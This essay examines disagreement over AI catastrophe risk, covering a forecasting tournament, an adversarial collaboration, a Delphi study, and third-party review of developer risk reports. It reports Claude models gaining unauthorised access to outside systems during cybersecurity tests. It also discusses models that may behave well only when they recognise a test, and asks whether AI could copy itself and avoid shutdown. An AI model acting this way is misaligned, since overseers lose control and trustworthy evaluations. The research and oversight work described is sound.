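Short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

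### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute tested both ideas with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

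The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put extinction from AI at under 1% in the tournament. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give a probability above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not measure how far experts in general disagree.

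Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

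| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Most of the modest convergence came from the concerned group, six of whom lowered their forecasts. Three of the six were responding to the news rather than to the sceptics, saying that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

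At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This is moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the gap, although people can often recite an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing. Beliefs can also persist through adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers.

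### How the researchers scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change the minds of people who disagree. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, most of which would have an answer by 2030, and collected quick forecasts on the best 33.

For each one, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would then be. The researchers worked out the rest from a rule that any consistent set of probabilities obeys:

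P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

A crux has a higher "value of information" for someone the more its answer would shift, on average, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that the answer to the crux is yes. A yes would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. At least half the people in each group had a crux roughly this informative or better, but such a crux is only 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

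A separate score measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. If they agree on how likely a yes is, and the same person will remain more worried whatever the answer, they should expect the gap to stay the same on average, because nobody can consistently expect to change their mind in a particular direction. A question can normally narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about its answer.

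An invented example shows what a good crux would look like:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 80% | 20% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |

If the true chance of a yes is 50%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 15.75 points, about a third smaller than before.

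A crux is a question whose answer could narrow the disagreement. The best one was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted demonstrations more than theory, so a yes would worry them, while a no would reassure the concerned group because years of progress would have passed without such abilities appearing. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by only about 5%.

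Several cruxes together might have a larger effect, but the researchers did not ask about combinations. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how much they could expect their views to change. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate above 1%.

The two groups also often wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, were a weak crux for both groups.

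### What the cruxes left unexplained

If events before 2030 explain so little, the groups must disagree mainly about what happens later. Both groups expect powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The concerned and sceptical groups differed much more on what would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median estimate was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm, close to the concerned group's 40%. These estimates are close partly because the period is longer and partly because the question defined harm more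 broadly, to include halving the population or making people very unhappy.

The sceptics also doubted that even a hostile AI could kill people in the remotest places. This explains part of the gap, but not most of it, because the two groups also disagreed about the probability of an AI disaster that killed over 60% of humanity before 2100. The sceptics' median estimate was 1%, and the other group's was 32%.

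The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Invented numbers show how much this starting point can matter. If catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 94% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. These results are close to the two groups' initial medians, although none of the individual probabilities looks extreme.

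The weak point in both calculations is the assumption that each outcome is independent of the others. A society that handles one danger well or badly will probably handle the next the same way. Allowing for this correlation raises the sceptics' figure and lowers the concerned group's, so each side has a reason to move towards the other.

Other evidence suggests that the dispute is about the future rather than the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast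 guests are not a random sample of experts, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them.

### The 2025 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk instead of debating one catastrophe in depth. They ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in rounds in which experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

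For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for AI misalignment, in which AI acts against people's goals or values, and for the four risks with the highest figures among those the paper ranks as most severe.

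| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions. These probabilities can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and a single disaster could count under several of them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues point out that the experts never estimated the combined probability.

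Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable intangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The first threshold is much higher than the second, since US regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths about a hundred times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. The worst hurricanes have cost that much. Online crime of all kinds cost Americans $20.9 billion in 2025, by the FBI's count, so five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. An expert who gave a probability of 20% may have been imagining a plague, a series of expensive cyberattacks or a slide into dictatorship.

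The panel was partly self-selected. The researchers wrote to people in their own database and asked them to suggest colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited this way, 163 completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. All participants needed either two years' relevant work experience or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may worry about AI more than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which may be the ones that worry them most. The number of people with relevant expertise ranged from 163 for opaque AI systems to 34 for environmental harm.

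The Delphi rounds produced considerable agreement on some questions, such as that the developers of general-purpose AI bear much of the responsibility for preventing harm, but not on the probability of catastrophe. Typical forecasts of severity clustered around "substantial" harm, which in human terms means up to 99 deaths, but the experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, which have no past cases to base an estimate on, than about risks such as cybercrime, which do. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements "rather than resolves" them. They suggest adversarial collaboration, though the 2023 attempt gives little reason to expect agreement.

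### Comparing the Delphi and tournament figures

The Delphi panel put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about 60 times lower, and its superforecasters put it at 0.01%, about 2,000 times lower. Saeri and colleagues say the estimates are difficult to compare, mainly because the definitions differ.

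| | Tournament | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over 10% of humanity dead, or about 800 million people | Over 1 million dead, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm |
| Period | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | To 2030 |
| Forecasts made | June–October 2022 | September–November 2025 |
| Assumption about precautions | Whatever participants expected | None beyond current practice, or pragmatic ones |
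| Respondents | Superforecasters, and experts in several fields | Specialists in AI risk, partly self-selected |
| Pooling | Median | Mean |
| Reward for accuracy | Yes | None described |

The right comparison is between the forecasts for 2030, and differences in time horizon explain none of the gap between them. Comparing the Delphi panel's 21.5% with the tournament experts' well-known 3% for extinction by 2100 mixes different periods as well as different harms.

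The Delphi estimate is 12% with pragmatic precautions and 21.5% without them, a difference of nearly a factor of two. The tournament's forecasters had to allow for whatever governments and companies would do, so 12% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

The way estimates are pooled could easily account for another factor of three. If seven experts in ten answered 5% and the other three answered 60%, the mean would be 21.5% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, so their median may well be far below the mean. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics' initial mean estimate was five times their median.

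With those two adjustments, the Delphi figure is about 4%, or 11 times the tournament experts' 0.35%. The difference in definitions could plausibly explain the whole gap. The tournament's experts thought a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100 was four times as likely as one that killed nearly everyone. The Delphi threshold for deaths is 800 times lower than a tenth of humanity, and a financial loss or a political collapse would also count.

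This reconciliation is rough because the 21.5% covers only one category of risk, so the Delphi panel's figure for AI as a whole would be higher. The tournament also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its experts might give different answers today, although the news in early 2023 made several of the concerned participants less worried.

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in the same months, and the published figures are medians for both groups, so no adjustment for these factors can reconcile their estimates. The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times as high as the superforecasters' for 2030 and almost six times as high for 2100. Neither better definitions nor eight weeks of structured argument has closed this gap.

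### The case for each group

The best argument for the superforecasters is that nobody chose them for their views on AI. People who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers, so a panel of specialists in AI risk will lean towards worry even if every member is honest and careful. The tournament's experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every potential cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that their higher estimates for AI may partly reflect a general tendency to give high numbers for extreme events, as well as any special knowledge of AI. The superforecasters were also as accurate overall as the experts on the questions with known answers, despite knowing less about the subjects.

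The first argument for the experts is that they predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, which is the only part of the dispute that events have tested. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years, where assuming that the world changes slowly usually produces good forecasts. The sceptics in the 2023 debate relied on the same assumption. It works for most purposes but would fail badly during very rapid change, which is when the concerned group expects the danger to come.

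The Delphi panel had over 200 people from 37 countries, with enough specialised knowledge to compare 24 kinds of harm. Its ranking of risks probably deserves more trust than its percentages, because the ranking would stay the same if the panel had overestimated every risk by the same factor. But the ranking still depends on how the experts weighed deaths against money and political freedom.

The experts have the better record so far on the speed of AI progress, but neither group has a record on whether that progress will kill people in large numbers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a single probability is not always the best way to express that risk. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high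 as 4/6. Publishing both numbers would show readers how much is unknown.

For some decisions the gap may not matter. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The gap matters more when precautions are expensive. A government might fund research at either probability, but halt AI development only at the higher one.

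Many more of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of progress, but this would be little evidence about the risk of extinction, since both sides of the 2023 debate already expected powerful AI this century.

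## What the cases share, and what carries over to AI

Months of argument barely narrowed the range of forecasts of AI catastrophe, but in several of the older disputes the estimates ended up much closer together.

| Case | What the estimates disagreed about | What the body did | Did the range narrow? | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | How much AI helps novices | The International AI Safety Report called the evidence "mixed" and gave no probability | A little, after the report came out | A randomised trial |
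| Jobs | Whether AI has cost young people jobs | The UN's AI panel credited national institutions with the difference | Yes, but not in the panel's report | Using one method in both countries |
| Chatbot deaths | Whether chatbots caused them | The UN panel described cases and gave no total | No | Nothing yet |
| AI catastrophe | Its probability, from almost zero to 65% | Independent researchers ran a tournament, a debate and a Delphi study | Barely | Debate, and news about governments' response |
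| Climate | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide, 1.5 to 4.5°C | The IPCC kept the old range for decades, then narrowed it | Yes, mostly at the lower end | Combining separate lines of evidence under one definition |
| Pesticides | Whether glyphosate causes cancer | Four bodies each applied their own rules | Partly | Separating hazard from risk |
| War deaths | Deaths in Darfur, 45,000 to almost 400,000 | A US audit office had 12 experts score six estimates | Partly | Low scores for the three highest estimates |
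| Radiation | Chernobyl deaths, 4,000 to 60,000 | A UN-led forum publicised the total for the most exposed people | Yes, from a factor of 15 to about 3 | Using the same population, period and risk factor |
| Earthquakes | Hazard at US nuclear plants, by "orders of magnitude" | A committee rewrote the rules for consulting experts | Yes, to "small factors" | A new way of questioning experts and combining their answers |

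Two of the largest reductions in disagreement required little new science. The range of Chernobyl estimates shrank by more than three-quarters once the totals covered the same people and years. Seismologists knew only slightly more when their estimates converged than when they had disagreed. A panel should check definitions and procedures first, because doing so costs far less than a trial or a 20-year study of farmers.

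Discussion helped the seismologists more than it helped the people arguing about AI catastrophe. Seismologists could test rival models of ground motion against recorded earthquakes. The two sides in the AI debate mostly disagreed about events decades away and had no comparable evidence to examine together.

In most of these cases, someone other than the official body narrowed the range of estimates. Danish economists applied the American method to their own data, and a team outside the IPCC combined the evidence on climate. They could do so because other researchers had published their methods and results. When a panel can't narrow the range itself, publishing its workings makes it possible for outsiders to do so.

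Nine well-documented disputes are not a random sample, and a range can narrow around the wrong number.

### A procedure for a panel on AI harm

A panel faced with clashing estimates of an AI harm could take six steps.

1. Fix the target quantity and write it down.
2. Restate every estimate in those terms, and set aside any that nobody can convert.
3. Split the remaining gap into factors that multiply to give the total.
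4. Grade the evidence for each factor separately. A total may combine a careful count with a wild guess, and a single grade would hide that.
5. Elicit expert judgment only on factors that the evidence can't settle. Experts write down their answers, with ranges, before they discuss them.
6. Publish dissent, along with the total that each dissenter's answer implies.

The order matters because experts who have not agreed on what quantity to estimate will answer different questions. Saeri and colleagues point out that the rounds of a Delphi study can remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions. This is useful, but it is a slow way to find out that two experts were considering different harms.

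Suppose a police agency estimates one country's yearly losses from AI-enabled fraud at $10 billion, and a security company estimates them at $80 billion. Each multiplied three numbers, all invented here:

| Factor | Police agency | Security company | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fraud losses (scope) | $20 billion (individuals) | $40 billion (individuals and businesses) | 2 | 33% |
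| Share attributed to AI | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 23% |
| Multiplier for unreported cases | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 44% |
| Total | $10 billion | $80 billion | 8 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply. Scope, for example, accounts for ln 2 / ln 8, or a third, of the gap.

The panel decides to estimate how much money individuals and businesses lost in one year that they would have kept if generative AI did not exist. Adding businesses doubles the agency's estimate to $20 billion and halves the gap to a factor of four. This assumes that businesses report fraud as often as individuals do, which the panel should check, since a company may hide an embarrassing loss.

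Next, the panel grades the evidence on unreported cases. The agency got its multiplier by phoning people who had reported an earlier crime, and they are probably more likely than most to report another. The company used an online poll, which people who had lost money were more likely to answer. The first bias lowers the multiplier and the second raises it. The panel prefers a national crime survey with a random sample, which gives a multiplier of 3.5, with a 90% interval from 2.5 to 4.9.

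The evidence on attribution is worse. The agency counted complaints that mentioned AI, while the company used software to flag messages that a machine had probably written. Both methods measure whether scammers used AI, not what victims would have lost without it. The panel therefore asks 12 experts how much of every $100 lost to fraud the victims would have kept without generative AI. The median best estimate is $24, and the median lower and upper ends of the experts' 90% ranges are $12 and $48.

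The central estimate is then

$40 billion × 24% × 3.5 = $33.6 billion

If the errors in the last two factors are independent and roughly lognormal, their ranges combine like this:

ln(high / low) = √[(ln(48 / 12))² + (ln(4.9 / 2.5))²] = 1.54

The high end is therefore e^1.54, or 4.7, times the low end, which gives a range from about $16 billion to $73 billion.

That range is not much narrower than $10 billion to $80 billion, but the panel now knows that attribution accounts for 81% of the uncertainty, measured as variance on the logarithmic scale. A perfect survey of unreported fraud would reduce the factor of 4.7 only to 4, while halving the uncertainty about attribution would reduce it to 2.6. The original estimates differed least over attribution, so a government that funded research only where they differed most would have missed the largest source of uncertainty.

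Two of the 12 experts put the share at just 3%, because they think scammers were already doing well without AI. This implies losses of about $4 billion. Medians don't show this view, so the panel prints the $4 billion figure next to the main estimate, with the two experts' reasons.

### What is harder for AI

Glyphosate is the same molecule it was in 1974, so a study that follows farmers for 20 years still applies when it comes out. AI models change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed models as they stood on 15 July. By the time the evaluation group METR published its first review of that report on 20 October, Anthropic had already assessed two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

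Tests also become less useful as models improve. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

The International AI Safety Report saves some time by accepting work that has not been peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, it chooses sources for their originality, their impact and their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, though it makes the result depend more on who writes the report. Splitting estimates into factors also makes updates faster. A better voice-cloning model may change the share of fraud that AI causes, but it probably won't change how many victims call the police, so a panel could update one factor and keep the rest.

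Developers own much of the key data, and outsiders often can't tell what is missing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, they found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious. A panel reporting in early August would have counted three incidents, and nobody outside the company could have corrected the count.

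A third difficulty is that a model may behave differently if something in the task reveals that it is a test. Tumour studies in mice don't have this problem, because recognising an experiment wouldn't change whether a mouse gets a tumour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in all of those. Evaluators should expect to see it misbehave once in 1,000 tests, which would lead them to underestimate the rate by a factor of ten.

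Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The four cybersecurity incidents involved the opposite mistake. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

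Finally, a harm that has never happened has no base rate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and there has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only a yearly probability above about 53%, because a 47% chance of avoiding catastrophe each year gives about a 5% chance of avoiding it for four years. Even this weak limit holds only if the risk stayed the same while the models improved.

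Expert forecasts can fill the gap, but they can look more certain than they are. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval only describes how precisely the study measured the experts' average answer, so a minister would be wrong to conclude from it that the true risk is at least 16.9%. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

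### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Regulators who assessed glyphosate could read confidential company studies that other scientists could not. METR has a similar role with AI developers, but it has no legal power to demand anything. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although developers give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

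In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

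METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But it reached that view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

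METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but its reason matters as much as its agreement. If the risk is low because models are limited, the rating needs revising as soon as they improve. A rating based on good safeguards might have stayed valid for longer.

METR had also accepted a conclusion while rejecting the case for it before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A panel could make this distinction a rule by publishing two grades for each finding, one for the evidence the developer presented and one for everything the panel knows.

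Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review. It did respond to a larger METR study in November, which looked at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier.

Better access came with limits on what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence it could not discuss. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of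 catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but the commercial one would apply equally to evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell which kind was redacted.

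The October terms let the company veto a review, so readers who see a mild one can't tell whether the company suppressed a harsher one. Unpublished trials made antidepressants look better than they were in the same way. A panel should insist on the right to announce that a review exists, whatever the company removes from it. It could also ask several developers for the same information, so that it is easier to notice when one doesn't answer and the others do. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

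### Proposals for new ways to assess AI

The UN's AI panel resembles a small IPCC, with government-backed appointments and a duty to inform policy without prescribing it. It could easily adopt the IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms. It could also arrange an outside audit of its methods, as the UN and the IPCC did in 2010 when they asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the whole IPCC process.

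The main argument against copying the rest is that the process is slow. The IPCC completed six assessments in its first 37 years. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives the summaries authority, but on an AI panel this would also let governments that host the largest AI developers weaken the wording. The IPCC relies on published research, while much of what an AI panel needs to know is in company files. Support from the United States is also doubtful. Bommasani thought the UN panel's role might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks to the UN in September 2025.

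Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise scientific consensus on AI policy. Bommasani argues that universities and companies produce evidence and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it, but nobody has the job of working out what scientists agree on. NeurIPS drew over 16,000 people in 2024, has an online system for reviewing papers, and could start with small pilots. Researchers would not have to agree on everything, since they could report remaining disagreements in calibrated terms, as IPCC authors do.

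NeurIPS would be a good place to settle what a model can do, but it is less suited to estimating harm because AI researchers have no special knowledge of epidemics, hiring or how many fraud victims don't report it. The AI industry also supplies many of the conference's participants and much of its funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage that, but such rules work better for reviewing one paper than for a policy question in which a large part of the field has a stake. Bommasani also warns that parallel attempts at consensus can fragment opinion. Because the UN panel was created after the proposal was made, that warning is now an argument against the proposal.

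Quantitative risk modelling would change the content of an assessment more than the institutions involved. Developers would map each route from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of every step. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to model serious risks. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system in which independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with a preset limit before allowing a release. This approach is close to the fraud example because critics can challenge one step at a time instead of the total.

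However, errors multiply as well. If a chain has five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, and 243 if they all go the same way. If the legal limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, a system with an estimated risk of 1 in 30,000 would pass, although even with independent errors its true risk could be 1 in 2,500. Nuclear engineers had far better data, and two groups still produced very different estimates for the same plants.

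Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that data are sparse and that nobody has settled how much risk society should tolerate. They found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Reactor designers know what each part is for and can often show that a particular failure won't happen. AI developers train their systems instead of specifying them part by part, so they can't yet give such guarantees. Risk models are worth building for AI because they expose assumptions, but regulators should not treat the final figure as precise enough to determine whether a system is released.

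The most recent proposal came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop a framework within a year, with credible, independent oversight. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

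Some of the less prominent parts of the speech would help a panel most. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, which would make it easier to define the quantity being estimated. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Data on near misses can partly make up for a missing base rate. If developers reported 40 near misses of a certain kind a year, and one in 200 could be expected to end in disaster, the implied rate would be one disaster every five years. Someone would still have to estimate the one in 200, but that is easier than estimating the probability of catastrophe this century.

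The case against Guterres's call is that the governments and companies that matter most may ignore it. He said that the ability to weaponize AI is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. The agreement President Trump reached with leading AI executives in September relies mostly on companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A framework that everyone could sign within a year might also contain very little.

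Combining oversight and assessment in one institution also creates a conflict of interest. An overseer that has approved a model has a reason to keep finding it safe, much as critics suspected the International Atomic Energy Agency of playing down Chernobyl because it promotes nuclear power. Governments could reduce this conflict by leaving estimates of harm to the existing UN panel and giving a separate body the power to inspect developers and share its findings. They would have to negotiate this without Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.
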